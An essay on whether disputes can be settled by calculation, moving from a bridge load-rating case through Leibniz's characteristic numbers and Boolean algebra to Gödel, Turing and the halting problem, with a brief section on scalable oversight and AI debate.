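# Can disagreements be settled by computation? From Leibniz's calculus to AI debate

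## What would it take to settle a disagreement by computation?

People settle a disagreement by computation when they agree to follow a step-by-step procedure that a clerk or a machine could carry out, and accept the result as the answer. An everyday example is two diners who dispute a bill and add it up again. In the seventeenth century, the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz hoped to settle nearly every kind of argument this way. Researchers who have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves are now interested in a version of the same idea. How far it can succeed depends a good deal on what the disagreement is about.

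Suppose a county engineer wants to close an old road bridge, and the county commissioner, who has to face the people who would drive the detour, wants to keep it open. Both have read the inspection report and both are honest. Their dispute over whether to close the bridge may contain as many as four separate disagreements, and arithmetic helps far more with some than with others.

### Four disagreements about one bridge

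The officials may disagree about what follows from figures that they both accept. Bridge owners in the United States must give each bridge a load rating. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines this as the analysis that determines how much vehicle load the bridge can safely carry. Leave out the safety margins and the calculation for one part of the bridge is short:

rating factor = (C − D) / L

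Here C is the strength of the part, D is how much of that strength the bridge's own weight uses, and L is how much a given truck would use. If C is 100 units, D is 64 and L is 30, the factor is 36/30, or 1.2, and the truck may cross. In an example from the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), a bridge with an operating rating of 64 tons has a factor of 1.78 for a 36-ton truck. If the factor falls below 1, the owner must restrict truck weights, and if the rating falls below 3 tons, the owner must close the bridge. If the engineer gets 0.9 and the commissioner gets 1.2 from the same inputs, at least one of them has made a mistake, and they can find it by checking the calculation together.

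A calculation can have correct arithmetic and still give the wrong answer because its inputs are wrong. On 28 January 2022 the Fern Hollow Bridge in Pittsburgh fell about 100 feet into a park with a bus and four cars on it. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found in *Collapse of the Fern Hollow Bridge, Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, January 28, 2022* (2024) that a 2014 load rating had overestimated the bridge's capacity. The asphalt on the deck was nearly twice as thick as the inspection reports indicated. The engineers had also used the wrong factor for the legs' strength under compression and had not properly allowed for the steel the legs had lost to corrosion. A rating that corrected these three errors would have required the city to close the bridge. *NTSB Faults Maintenance, Inspection Oversight for Fern Hollow Bridge Collapse*,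 an article in the trade magazine ENR, gives the corrected weight limit as 3 tons, down from 26. Repeating the 2014 arithmetic would have given 26 again. In the toy calculation above, if extra asphalt raises D from 64 to 74, the factor drops from 1.2 to 0.87.

Even a load rating with good inputs does not determine how likely the bridge is to fail next year. Suppose the engineer puts the chance at 1 in 50 and the commissioner at 1 in 500. Nobody can rerun the year a thousand times to check. The two can look up how often similar bridges have failed, but they may then disagree about which bridges are similar. Evidence ought to narrow this disagreement about facts and probabilities, but it may not end unless the bridge collapses.

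The word "deficient" also needs an agreed definition. According to FHWA's *Tables of Frequently Requested NBI Information* (the NBI is the National Bridge Inventory), a bridge is structurally deficient if inspectors rate the condition of its deck, superstructure, substructure or culvert at 4 or less. Before the 2018 data, a bridge could also be labeled deficient if inspectors gave a very low rating to how well water could pass beneath it. A bridge in fair repair over a bad waterway could therefore lose the label from one year's data to the next without any work being done on it. Iowa's transportation department (Iowa DOT, 2026) attached a note to its count of deficient county bridges for 2021 because the federal definition had changed. A low rating also doesn't necessarily mean that a bridge is dangerous. Maryland State Highway Administration's *"Poor" Rated Bridges* describes a scale from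 zero to nine on which 4 or below is "poor", but explains that a poor rating does not mean a bridge is unsafe and that the state closes unsafe bridges.

Suppose the engineer calls the bridge deficient because its deck scored a 4, and the commissioner denies it, meaning that the bridge will not fall down. They could agree about the deck and the chance of a fall and still argue about whether the bridge is deficient. The philosopher David Chalmers discusses such cases in *Verbal Disputes*, where he calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. In William James's classic example, a man circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing in front of it, beside it and behind it.

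A useful test is to forbid the disputed word and see whether the parties still disagree. If the officials have nothing left to dispute once they can't say "deficient", they were disagreeing about the word. But as Chalmers points out, the meaning of a word can matter a great deal when people have to decide whether someone has broken a law or kept a contract. If the state pays to replace only deficient bridges, the county's funding depends on the label. A numerical cut-off helps, but an inspector still has to look at a rusty beam and decide whether to rate it 4 or 5. The NTSB found that several inspectors failed to rate the superstructure at Fern Hollow accurately over more than 15 years.

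Suppose, finally, that the officials have sorted all of this out. They agree that the chance of collapse next year is 1 in 200 and that a collapse would kill three people. They also agree that closing the bridge would delay 500 drivers a day by six minutes each, which is 18,250 hours a year, or $365,000 if an hour is worth $20. They can still disagree about whether to close it, because they may differ on how much inconvenience is justified to avoid a small risk of death.

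Governments do put numbers on this. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives a value of $14.2 million per "statistical life" for analyses with 2025 as their base year. The phrase refers to small risks spread over many people. In the example from the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize "Statistical Lives" Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*, 100,000 people would each pay an average of $50 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying. Together they would pay $5 million to prevent one expected death, so that is the value of a statistical life for that group and risk.

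If a life is valued at $14.2 million, leaving the county's bridge open for a year carries an expected loss of 3 × $14.2 million / 200, or $213,000. The detour costs more than that, so the bridge stays open. But if the three people are children on a school bus, the officials might double the value of each life, as the US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed for children in 2023. The expected loss is then $426,000, which is more than the detour costs, so the bridge closes. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) quotes a comment in which W. Kip Viscusi of Vanderbilt Law School told the commission that there was "no sound rationale" for its approach. The officials can easily do either calculation, but they disagree about which value to use, and even a year of inspecting the bridge wouldn't settle that. Some people would also refuse to put any number on a life.

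The disagreements also interact. With these figures, doubling the value of a life changes the decision only if the yearly chance of collapse is between about 1 in 233 and 1 in 117. The bridge closes under either valuation at the engineer's original estimate of 1 in 50, and stays open under either at the commissioner's 1 in 500. So two people who agree on the odds may reach the same decision about the bridge even if they never agree on the value of a life.

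### Five requirements

For a computation to settle a dispute, the parties need a common language in which to put the question, premises that they share, and rules of inference that they both accept. The procedure has to finish in the time they have. And they have to accept the result when it comes. The parts of the bridge dispute do unequally well:

| Question | Common language | Shared premises | Agreed rules | Finishes in time | Parties accept the result |
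|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the load calculation follow? | Yes | Yes, if both accept the measurements | Yes, those of an official manual | Yes | Yes, the law obliges them |
| How likely is failure? | Yes | In part; they start from different odds | Mostly, the rules of probability | Perhaps not; the best evidence may come too late | Only if both trust the estimate |
| Is the bridge "deficient"? | Only once they fix a definition | Yes, apart from borderline scores | Yes, once they have the definition | Yes | For funding, yes; in conversation, maybe not |
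| How much inconvenience is a small risk of death worth? | Only if both will price a life | No | Only if both accept adding up costs and benefits | Yes | Often not |

The load calculation settles disagreements so well because other people had already decided how to rate a bridge and what must be done about the result. The section on *Inspection procedures* in the eCFR tells bridge owners which manual to use. They have three months to produce a rating after a first inspection or a significant change, and 30 days to post a weight limit if the rating calls for one. They must close a bridge immediately if it meets the criteria for closure, such as being able to carry less than 3 tons, even if the commissioner in charge thinks the manual is absurd.

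Parties can sometimes supply a missing requirement by agreement. The two officials might decide to use the $14.2 million figure, although neither believes it, because they need a figure and this one predates their disagreement. The calculation would then give them a decision, but no reason for either to change their mind about what a life is worth.

### Finding an answer, checking it, imposing it

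"Settling by computation" can mean several things that are easily confused, including finding an answer and checking one. Finding an answer is often much harder. To find the weakest part of the bridge, the engineer may have to calculate a factor for every part. But once the engineer has named one beam and shown that its factor is 0.87, the commissioner can check the claim with a subtraction and a division, without repeating the search. If the engineer claims instead that no part falls below 1, the commissioner can't confirm it by looking at a single beam.

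A computer can also verify a proof that people don't yet understand. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open mathematical problems. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that some of the results came with certificates from Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, and that people understood almost none of the results yet. The certificates established that those theorems were true, but learning why they were true would take months of reading.

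DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object that a theorem becomes shared knowledge only after mathematicians have read, criticised and absorbed it, which requires human attention, a limited resource. This is a good point about what mathematics is for, but it doesn't change what the certificate shows about the narrower question of whether the theorem is true.

A verdict, by contrast, can end a dispute without anyone finding or checking anything. An arbitrator decides the dispute for the parties, while a mediator helps them reach their own agreement. The Australian Attorney-General's Department's *International commercial mediation* explains that a judge or an arbitrator has the authority to bind the parties but a mediator does not. If the officials take their quarrel to an arbitrator who orders the bridge closed, the bridge closes, though the commissioner may still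 think the engineer was wrong. The officials have accepted the result in the sense that they abide by it. They could have agreed to abide by a coin toss, so their acceptance is no evidence that the verdict was correct.

### Why the question is practical now

People who supervise AI systems are increasingly in the commissioner's position. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot reliably evaluate unaided. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a plausible case in which an AI agent works for 12 hours in a sealed data centre, does what would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. To reward good work and correct bad work, the developer has to tell them apart, but cannot spend two weeks checking every paper. Automatic tests help with some tasks,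 but *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that many tasks have descriptions too subjective or fuzzy for such tests, so a human has to verify the output.

One proposal is AI debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other and a weaker judge picks the winner. The judge can be a person or, as in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), a less capable AI model. Debate is meant to let the judge check a claim without being able to reproduce the computation behind it, much as the commissioner can check one beam. Other proposals, including *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), borrow from mediation instead. Buhl and colleagues confine their plan to questions about AI research that involve no value judgements. A county that applied the same restriction could ask the debaters how likely the bridge is to fail,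 but would have to decide for itself what a life is worth.

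## How did Leibniz plan to replace argument with calculation?

Around 1300 Ramon Llull, a philosopher and missionary from Majorca, devised a tool for winning religious disputes. He took nine attributes of God that Christians, Jews and Muslims all accepted, such as goodness, greatness and eternity, gave each a letter, and wrote the letters around the rims of concentric paper wheels. Turning the wheels produced different combinations of attributes for a disputant to argue from, but the disputant still had to work out what followed from each one. Llull hoped that Jews and Muslims who accepted the attributes would find that they had to accept the Trinity too.

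In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes described reasoning as reckoning, by which he meant adding and subtracting names. For example, adding "living" and "rational" to "body" gives "man". Hobbes did not supply a notation for such sums.

Leibniz drew on both Llull and Hobbes. Eco, in *Characteristica and Calculus*, names Llull's art among Leibniz's first sources. In *Dissertation on the Art of Combinations* (1666), Leibniz, at 20, treated building complex concepts from simple ones as a problem in arithmetic. He also agreed with Hobbes that reasoning is calculation, but rejected his view that truth depends on the names people happen to choose. Couturat, in *The Logic of Leibniz* (2012), a French study of 1901 now in English, describes a dialogue of August 1677 in which Leibniz replied that people choose their signs, but once they have, they cannot choose which combinations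 are true. The number ten could be written differently, but no choice of numerals would make it prime. If Hobbes had been right, two people with different definitions could calculate correctly and reach opposite answers, and neither would be mistaken.

### A language and a calculus

Leibniz described the plan in *The Art of Discovery*, written in 1685. In the English version on the mathematics history site MacTutor, he wants to make reasoning as tangible as that of mathematicians, so that people can find a mistake at a glance. When they disagree, they can say "Let us calculate" and see "without further ado" who is right. The more famous scene is in a related Latin text, *On the Universal Science*. There he wrote that two philosophers would have no more reason to quarrel than two accountants. They would pick up their pens, sit down at their abacuses, call in a friend if they liked, and say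 "Let us calculate!"

Leibniz was thinking of quarrels in the universities. He was fond of a story about the scholar Isaac Casaubon, whose guides at the Sorbonne showed him a hall where people had held disputations for centuries. Casaubon asked what they had concluded. Leibniz's essay *Discours touchant la methode de la certitude et l'art d'inventer* has a subtitle about ending disputes and making great progress in a short time.

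Leibniz's plan had two parts. The first was the universal characteristic, a written language whose signs would stand for concepts rather than words. Simple concepts would have simple signs, and a complex concept's sign would combine the signs of its parts, so a reader could see from the sign what the concept contained. Chemists and astronomers already had symbols that stood directly for things, but Leibniz thought that, of the existing signs, people could reason by rearranging only those of arithmetic and algebra, which he regarded as samples of the language he wanted. The second part was the *calculus ratiocinator*, or calculus of reasoning, a set of rules for operating on the signs. Anyone who followed the rules would be making a deduction, and a fallacy would show up as an error in the calculation.

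How much a notation can do is easiest to see with numbers. A child who learns decimal arithmetic has to memorise that 3 × 3 = 9. In binary, 3 is 11 and 9 is 1001, and the multiplication runs

11 × 11 = 110 + 11 = 1001

which takes nothing beyond the rules for 0 and 1. Leibniz preferred binary numerals for this reason. The notation that he invented for the infinitesimal calculus is a grander case, and Couturat regards it as the most successful sample of the whole project. With it, people could solve by routine problems that had previously called for ingenuity.

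Leibniz thought that philosophers had only had advice on how to reason. Descartes had told his readers to think clearly and to go from the simple to the complex. Leibniz compared this to telling a man who has to cross a bridge at night to walk straight ahead. The characteristic, Leibniz's planned symbolic language, would put a parapet on each side of the bridge.

Leibniz claimed that his method covered everything reason alone can discover, in ethics and metaphysics as well as in mathematics. It did not cover facts that someone has to observe or measure, such as the thickness of the asphalt on the Fern Hollow Bridge. He also told Henry Oldenburg, the secretary of the Royal Society in London, that anyone who learned the language would learn the encyclopedia along with it. But somebody would have to write a large part of the encyclopedia before anyone could use the language, because nobody can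 design a sign that shows what gold is without already knowing what gold is.

### Multiplying concepts

In the spring of 1679 Leibniz tested the idea with ordinary numbers. Glashoff, in *On Leibniz' Characteristic Numbers*, counts nine manuscripts containing three successive systems. Leibniz started by giving each concept a number. If "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, then "man", which he defined as "rational animal", is 2 × 3 = 6. "Every man is an animal" is true because 2 divides 6, but "Every animal is a man" is false because 6 does not divide 2.

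Leibniz wanted to reproduce Aristotle's logic, which deals with statements of four forms: every S is P, no S is P, some S is P, and some S is not P. In a syllogism, one such statement follows from two others. Leibniz needed only one more test, for "some S is P", because "some S is not P" is the negation of "every S is P", and "no S is P" is the negation of "some S is P".

Leibniz first thought that "some S is P" should be true when one term's number divides the other's. This works for "some animals are men", but if "man" is 6 and "musical" is 5, neither number divides the other, so "some men are musical" comes out false. He then reasoned that some men are musical if there is a kind of man, the musical man, that falls under both concepts. In numbers, this means that 6 and 5 should have a common multiple, which they do, 30. But any two numbers have a common multiple. If "stone" is 7, then 42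 is a multiple of both 6 and 7, so "some men are stones" comes out true. Under this test, no statement of the form "no S is P" could ever be true.

Leibniz briefly considered using negative numbers for negative concepts, with −2 for "not an animal" and −3 for "not rational". But (−2) × (−3) = 6, the number for "man", so something that was neither an animal nor rational would be a man.

The third system gives each concept a pair of numbers. We can think of the first number as recording what the concept includes and the second as recording what it excludes. The two numbers in a pair must be coprime, meaning that they have no common factor apart from 1, since otherwise a concept would include and exclude the same thing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz* sets out the rules:

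- "Every S is P" holds if P's first number divides S's first number and P's second number divides S's second.
- "No S is P" holds if the first number of either concept has a factor in common with the second number of the other.
- "Some S is P" holds whenever "no S is P" fails, and "some S is not P" holds whenever "every S is P" fails.

Take the syllogism that every wise person is pious, no pious person is miserable, and therefore no wise person is miserable. Let "wise" be (70, 33), "pious" (10, 3) and "miserable" (5, 14).

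| Statement | Calculation | Holds? |
|---|---|---|
| Every wise person is pious | 10 divides 70, and 3 divides 33 | Yes |
| No pious person is miserable | 10 and 14 share the factor 2 | Yes |
| No wise person is miserable | 70 and 14 share the factors 2 and 7 | Yes |

The conclusion holds for any numbers that fit the premises. If every wise person is pious, each number for "wise" is a multiple of the corresponding number for "pious". So any factor that makes "pious" incompatible with "miserable" is also a factor of the corresponding number for "wise".

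In this scheme, an inference is valid if its conclusion holds under every choice of numbers that makes its premises hold, so one counterexample refutes it. Somebody might argue that every wise person is pious and some pious people are rich, so some wise people must be rich. If "rich" is assigned (13, 7), then the 10 in "pious" has no common factor with the 7 in "rich", and neither do 13 and 3, so some pious people are rich. But the 70 in "wise" shares a factor of 7 with the 7 in "rich", so no wise person is rich. The argument is therefore invalid, and both parties can check this in about a minute.

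The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz showed in 1951 that the pairs validate all the syllogisms that logicians accept and none that they reject. Glashoff uses this result to dismiss an old complaint that the system was faulty. But the system had no way to handle "not". Swapping a term's two numbers is the natural idea, but it fails. It would make "not wise" (33, 70) and "not pious" (3, 10). If every wise person is pious, then everyone who is not pious is not wise, but for the numbers to show this, 33 would have to divide 3 and 70 would have to divide 10. In the last of the manuscripts, Leibniz tried to turn "no man is a stone" into "every man is a non-stone", ran into this problem, and stopped. He left no explanation, so Glashoff can only guess that this was why Leibniz gave up the numbers.

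All of these numbers are made up. They can show that a conclusion follows from certain premises, much as the load formula shows what follows from the inspectors' measurements, but they give no reason to believe that wise people are pious. According to the encyclopedia, Leibniz apparently hoped that people would one day discover the true numbers and use them to calculate whether any statement was true, but in 1679 he settled for testing inferences.

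### Proving who should be king of Poland

Ten years earlier, before he had any of these methods, Leibniz had tried to settle a political dispute by proof. King John Casimir of Poland abdicated in September 1668, and the Polish nobility had to elect his successor. Leibniz's patron, the diplomat Johann Christian von Boineburg, was to campaign in Warsaw for a German prince, Philip Wilhelm of Neuburg. Leibniz, then 22, spent the winter writing for the campaign. His main work was the *Specimen demonstrationum politicarum* ("specimen of political demonstrations"), in which an invented Lithuanian named Georgius Ulicovius offered proofs that the Poles ought to choose Philip Wilhelm.

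Voisé (1967), in *Leibniz's Model of Political Thinking*, analysed the proofs. Leibniz's book has about 350 pages and 60 numbered propositions. He argued for the propositions in chains of syllogisms, in which the conclusion of one serves as a premise of the next, and illustrated them with Polish history. To prove that whatever is disgraceful is dangerous, for example, he argued that disgrace reduces a person's honour, and that honour is a reputation for power. People who seem less powerful seem easier to harm, people are readier to do what seems easy, and it is dangerous to have others ready to harm you. The argument is quite good if honour is only a reputation for power, but a reader who thinks honour is something else can reject that premise.

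A more important proof concerned the nobles, who were the voters. Leibniz argued that the good of the Polish republic is the same as the good of its nobility. The nobles control the votes in the diet (the Polish parliament), so they control the diet. The diet represents the republic, so they also control the republic. The republic's rights and its legal person have therefore passed to the nobles. Since the nobles and the republic are then one person, what is good for one is good for the other.

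To get from "the nobles have the republic's person in their power" to "the nobles and the republic are one person", Leibniz needed the general principle that whoever has another's person in their power coincides with that person. Voisé noticed that Leibniz left this premise out, and calls it dubious at the least. A guardian has legal power over a child, but nobody infers that whatever enriches the guardian is good for the child. Because Leibniz numbered his steps, a reader three centuries later could easily locate the gap between the sixth and the seventh, which is a point in favour of his method.

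The case for Philip Wilhelm himself depended on a premise that Leibniz introduced near the end, that the best king would come from the Jagiellonian dynasty, Poland's former royal house, or from among its relatives, who included Philip Wilhelm. A nobleman who wanted a native Pole could have accepted every syllogism as valid and still rejected the conclusion by rejecting that premise. Boineburg had also picked the candidate before Leibniz began writing. Mathematicians usually know what they are trying to prove too, but they have to prove it from axioms that their critics accept, while Leibniz was free to look for premises that favored his candidate.

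The electors probably never saw the book. The editors' introduction to Leibniz's *Sämtliche Schriften und Briefe* (1983) traces its progress through the prince's letters. The prince sent the full manuscript to Königsberg on 1 April 1669. On 7 May his agent reported that the town had only one press and that even five more weeks would hardly be enough to print the book. The election had already opened in Warsaw on 2 May. On 19 June the nobles passed over all the foreign candidates and chose one of their own, Michael Wiśniowiecki. So the result is no evidence about whether the proofs could have persuaded anybody. The editors doubt that they could have. They think the book was the first attempt to treat a purely political and historical subject strictly in the manner of a mathematics textbook, and that it also shows how unbearable such an exercise is.

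### Weighing reasons

When a question could not be answered with certainty, Leibniz wanted people to calculate how probable each answer was on the evidence they had. In the *New Essays on Human Understanding*, written in the early 1700s, he called for a new kind of logic that would deal with degrees of probability. He noted that lawyers had already made a start by distinguishing full proofs from half proofs. He liked the old saying that we should weigh reasons and not count them, but complained that nobody had yet worked out how to weigh them.

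Games of chance were the obvious place to begin, because one can list the equally possible cases. But it is easy to miscount them. In 1714 Leibniz wrote that with two dice a player is as likely to throw 12 as 11, since each total can come about in only one way. Calculation can settle this dispute, and it shows that Leibniz was wrong. Of the 36 equally possible throws, one gives 12 and two give 11, because either die may show the 5.

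Most uncertain questions do not come with a list of equally possible cases. In 1703 the Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli wrote to Leibniz about estimating probabilities from experience instead, such as from records of how long people live. Leibniz objected that new diseases keep appearing, so no number of recorded deaths determines what nature may do in future. The engineer and the commissioner have the same difficulty with last century's bridge failures. Voisé says that Leibniz did not concede the point to Bernoulli until 1714. Bernoulli was right that records are evidence, but Leibniz's objection also has merit, since somebody still has to judge whether next year will resemble the years on record.

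Scholars disagree about how much weight to give this side of Leibniz. In *Leibniz's two-pronged dialectic*, Dascal argues that Leibniz had a "soft" rationality as central to his thought as the "hard" rationality of proof and calculation. He reports that several prominent specialists reject this view. The remark about the scales fits either reading. Leibniz may have thought that weighing reasons was a calculation whose numbers he had not yet found, or that it would always take judgement. He never produced the scales, so in practice it still took judgement.

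### The missing dictionary

Leibniz also never produced the dictionary needed to run the calculus on real disputes, which would have listed the simplest concepts, given each a number, and analysed every other concept into them. In an essay that Lacerda has translated into Portuguese, he wrote that he did not know whether anyone had yet seen how to give each thing its characteristic number, and that learned men had confessed they did not understand him when he brought it up. In the same essay he estimated that a few well-chosen people could finish the work in five years. By 1684 he was more cautious and would not say whether people could ever fully analyse their concepts into the simplest ones.

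According to Glashoff, Leibniz did not ask how to calculate suitable numbers for a given set of statements, and only wrote down small examples that worked. Such a method would have helped to test inferences, but it would not have supplied the dictionary, because the numbers would only have encoded statements that people already accepted. A commentary in Leibniz's *Wstępne uwagi o charakterystyce powszechnej* (1999), a Polish edition of his remarks on the characteristic, makes a similar objection. The link between a number and a supposed first concept is a convention, so calculating with the numbers does not help anyone find out what the first concepts are.

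I think this is the deepest problem with the plan, and better logic would not have removed it.

If the two officials disagree about whether a bridge with a worn deck is deficient, they will also disagree about which number to assign to "deficient", and they will have to settle that before either can do the division.

Leibniz's calculus has a better record than its reputation suggests. He published almost none of his logic, and most of it stayed in the library at Hanover until Couturat published a large selection in 1903. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Couturat admired Leibniz but judged the logic largely a failure. He blamed Leibniz's habit of treating "every man is an animal" as a claim about what the concept "man" contains rather than about which things are men and which are animals. In 1962 the historians William and Martha Kneale added that Leibniz never found a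 calculus that covered even the whole syllogism. That is hard to reconcile with what Łukasiewicz had shown about the number pairs in 1951.

From 1990 the German philosopher Wolfgang Lenzen put together the fragments that Leibniz wrote after he had given up on numbers. In these, letters stand for concepts, and AB is the concept that combines A and B. "Every A is B" becomes the equation A = AB, since adding "animal" to "man" changes nothing if "man" already contains it. Now suppose that every A is B and every B is C, so that A = AB and B = BC. Substituting equals for equals gives

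A = AB = A(BC) = (AB)C = AC

and so every A is C. The whole syllogism takes one line of algebra, with no need for anyone to know the true number of anything.

Leibniz also found workable laws for "not", which he had failed to do in 1679. Lenzen showed that adding one law, that a self-contradictory concept contains every concept, makes the system equivalent to the algebra that the English mathematician George Boole published in the nineteenth century. A few of Leibniz's own laws also need a restriction. For example, he held that no concept contains its own negation, which is false of a contradictory concept such as "round square". These repairs are small, and Lenzen's case on the logic is stronger than Couturat's. But Lenzen assembled the system, and Boole worked out his algebra independently.

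Even the repaired algebra covers only part of ordinary reasoning. It cannot express relations such as driving, so it cannot show that if every truck is a vehicle, then anyone who drives a truck drives a vehicle. Logicians devised notations for relations in the second half of the nineteenth century, and their successors could then ask whether some procedure would answer every question written in such a notation.

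## What did undecidability rule out, and what did it leave possible?

In 1854 Boole published *The Laws of Thought*, a full account of his algebra. In it, letters stand for classes of things, 1 for everything and 0 for nothing. If x is the class of men and y the class of animals, "every man is an animal" becomes x(1 − y) = 0, meaning that nothing is both a man and not an animal. The same algebra works for whole statements, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Anyone can test an argument built from "and", "or", "not" and "if" by trying every combination of true and false. An argument with three statements has eight combinations to try.

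The German mathematician Gottlob Frege added relations in *Begriffsschrift* ("concept-script"), a short book of 1879. He used variables and a sign for "every", from which he could also build "some". Put into words, the argument about trucks that defeated the older algebra now runs:

- For every x, if x is a truck, then x is a vehicle.
- So for every y, if there is a truck x such that y drives x, then there is a vehicle x such that y drives x.

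Frege's rules lead from the first line to the second in a few small steps, and someone who didn't know what a truck was could check each one. In his preface, Frege praised Leibniz's idea of a universal characteristic but thought it was too vast to have got past the preparatory stage. His own language was more modest. It shows how sentences are put together but leaves words like "truck" and "drives" unanalysed, so it gave Leibniz's successors a calculus for reasoning but no dictionary to define the words.

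### Hilbert's question

A method for checking every step of a proof does not by itself provide a method for finding one. In 1928 David Hilbert, the leading German mathematician, and his student Wilhelm Ackermann asked for such a method in a logic textbook. They wanted a decision procedure, a mechanical method that correctly answers every yes-or-no question of a given kind in finitely many steps. The procedure had to determine, for any formula in the core of Frege's language, now called first-order logic, whether the formula is valid, meaning true whatever its letters stand for. This problem is known as the *Entscheidungsproblem*, German for "decision problem".

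A procedure for deciding whether a formula is valid would also decide what follows from any finite set of axioms, because a conclusion follows from them exactly when the formula "if the axioms are true, then so is the conclusion" is valid. Two geometers who disagreed about whether a statement followed from their axioms could have a clerk apply the procedure to that formula. Hilbert was confident that every mathematical problem had a solution, and such a procedure would have come close to what Leibniz promised, at least for people who already shared their axioms.

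### Gödel, Church and Turing

The first limit came in 1931, when the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel proved his first incompleteness theorem. If a list of axioms can be recognised by a machine, is consistent (it never leads to a contradiction), and covers the basic arithmetic of whole numbers, including both addition and multiplication, then there is a sentence about whole numbers that the axioms neither prove nor refute. Gödel's own version assumed slightly more than consistency, and the American logician J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra condition in 1936.

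Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, built up by multiplying primes, so that "this proof establishes that formula" became a statement of arithmetic. He then constructed a sentence G which amounts to "no number is the number of a proof of G". If the axioms proved G, that proof would have a number, and it could be shown from the axioms by calculation that this was the number of a proof of G, so the axioms would also prove that G was false. Consistent axioms therefore do not prove G. Since this is what G states, G is true, and axioms whose consequences are all true cannot refute it either.

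The theorem left Hilbert's question open, because there might still be a procedure for determining which statements follow from given axioms. Proving that no such procedure exists required a definition of "procedure". Alan Turing based his on a person working out a sum on paper. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) describes a machine that has a finite number of conditions and reads one square of a paper tape at a time. Its current condition and the symbol on the square determine whether it writes, erases or moves one square left or right, and which condition comes next. One example has four conditions and prints 0 and 1 alternately forever.

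Turing then encoded each machine's table of rules as a number. His number for the machine that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 has 47 digits and begins 31332531. Anyone can recover the machine from this number, whereas Leibniz had to invent his numbers for "wise" and "pious". Turing also designed a universal machine that reads another machine's description from its tape and does what that machine would do. Computers that run programs work on the same principle.

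A program can take the text of any program as input, including its own. The standard proof that there are questions no procedure can answer depends on this. Suppose a program H reads any program and any input and always reports correctly whether that program would eventually stop on that input.

1. Write a new program, D, which reads the text of a program P and uses H to find out whether P would stop if it were given P's own text.
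2. If H reports that P would stop, D goes into an endless loop. If H reports that P would run for ever, D stops.
3. Now run D on the text of D. If H reports that D will stop, D loops for ever. If H reports that D will run for ever, D stops.
4. H is wrong in both cases, although it was supposed to be right about every program. So nobody can write H.

This is the halting problem. Turing asked a slightly different question, whether a machine will keep printing digits forever, but the argument is of the same kind.

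A logician can write any machine's rules as premises in first-order logic. One premise might be "for every time t, if the machine is in condition 3 at t and is reading a 0, then at t + 1 it is in condition 5 and one square to the right." Another describes the tape at the start, and the conclusion is "there is a time at which the machine stops." If the machine stops after 900 steps, the premises fix its state after one step, then after two, and so on up to 900, so the conclusion follows. If it never stops, its endless run is a case in which the premises are all true and the conclusion is false, so the conclusion does not follow. A decision procedure for validity would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

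The American logician Alonzo Church had reached the same answer shortly before by a different method. Turing acknowledged this and sketched a proof that his definition of calculability and Church's were equivalent. Both results depend on these definitions capturing everything a clerk could do by following rules. Nobody can prove that they do, since "what a clerk could do" is not a mathematical notion, but in ninety years nobody has found a mechanical method that a Turing machine could not carry out.

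### What a search can still settle

A class of questions is undecidable if no decision procedure exists for it. Someone may still be able to answer particular questions in the class, and there is often a systematic way to try.

Gödel had already proved in 1929 that every valid inference in first-order logic has a proof by the ordinary rules. A computer can therefore go through all possible strings of symbols, shortest first, and check whether each one is a proof of the conclusion in dispute. This search will eventually find a proof if the inference is valid, but it may never end if the inference is invalid. Logicians therefore call the class of valid inferences semi-decidable.

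Arithmetic provides an example of such a search. For decades nobody knew whether there were three whole numbers, positive or negative, whose cubes add up to 33, so nobody could tell whether a search for them would ever finish. In 2019 the mathematician Andrew Booker found three by computer, each 16 digits long, and anyone can now confirm the answer by multiplication. Hilbert had asked in 1900 for a method that would determine whether any given equation of this general kind has a whole-number solution, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such method exists.

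People who dispute an inference are therefore not in equal positions. If the inference is valid, a search for a proof will eventually find one, but if it is invalid, that search may never end. The person who denies that it is valid can instead search through finite imaginary situations for one in which the premises are true and the conclusion false. This would quickly refute the bad argument about wise, pious and rich people. But the search would go on for ever if the argument were that every event has an earlier event, anything earlier than an earlier event is itself earlier, and so some event is earlier than itself. A person can see in a minute that this argument is invalid, because the past might have no beginning. No finite situation shows this, since a finite collection of events that met the premises would have to run in a circle, which would make the conclusion true.

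For any single yes-or-no question, there is a program that prints the right answer, because one program prints "yes", another prints "no", and one of them is correct. This doesn't help anyone who doesn't know which, but it shows why the proofs of Church and Turing concern infinite classes of questions and cannot make one particular dispute unanswerable. For example, mathematicians had long known how to write a program that stops if and only if the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is false. The conjecture was therefore an instance of the halting problem, and nobody could settle it for 167 years. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic released a proof, found with the help of its model Claude, that the hypothesis is true,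 which means the program never stops.

### Where a procedure always works

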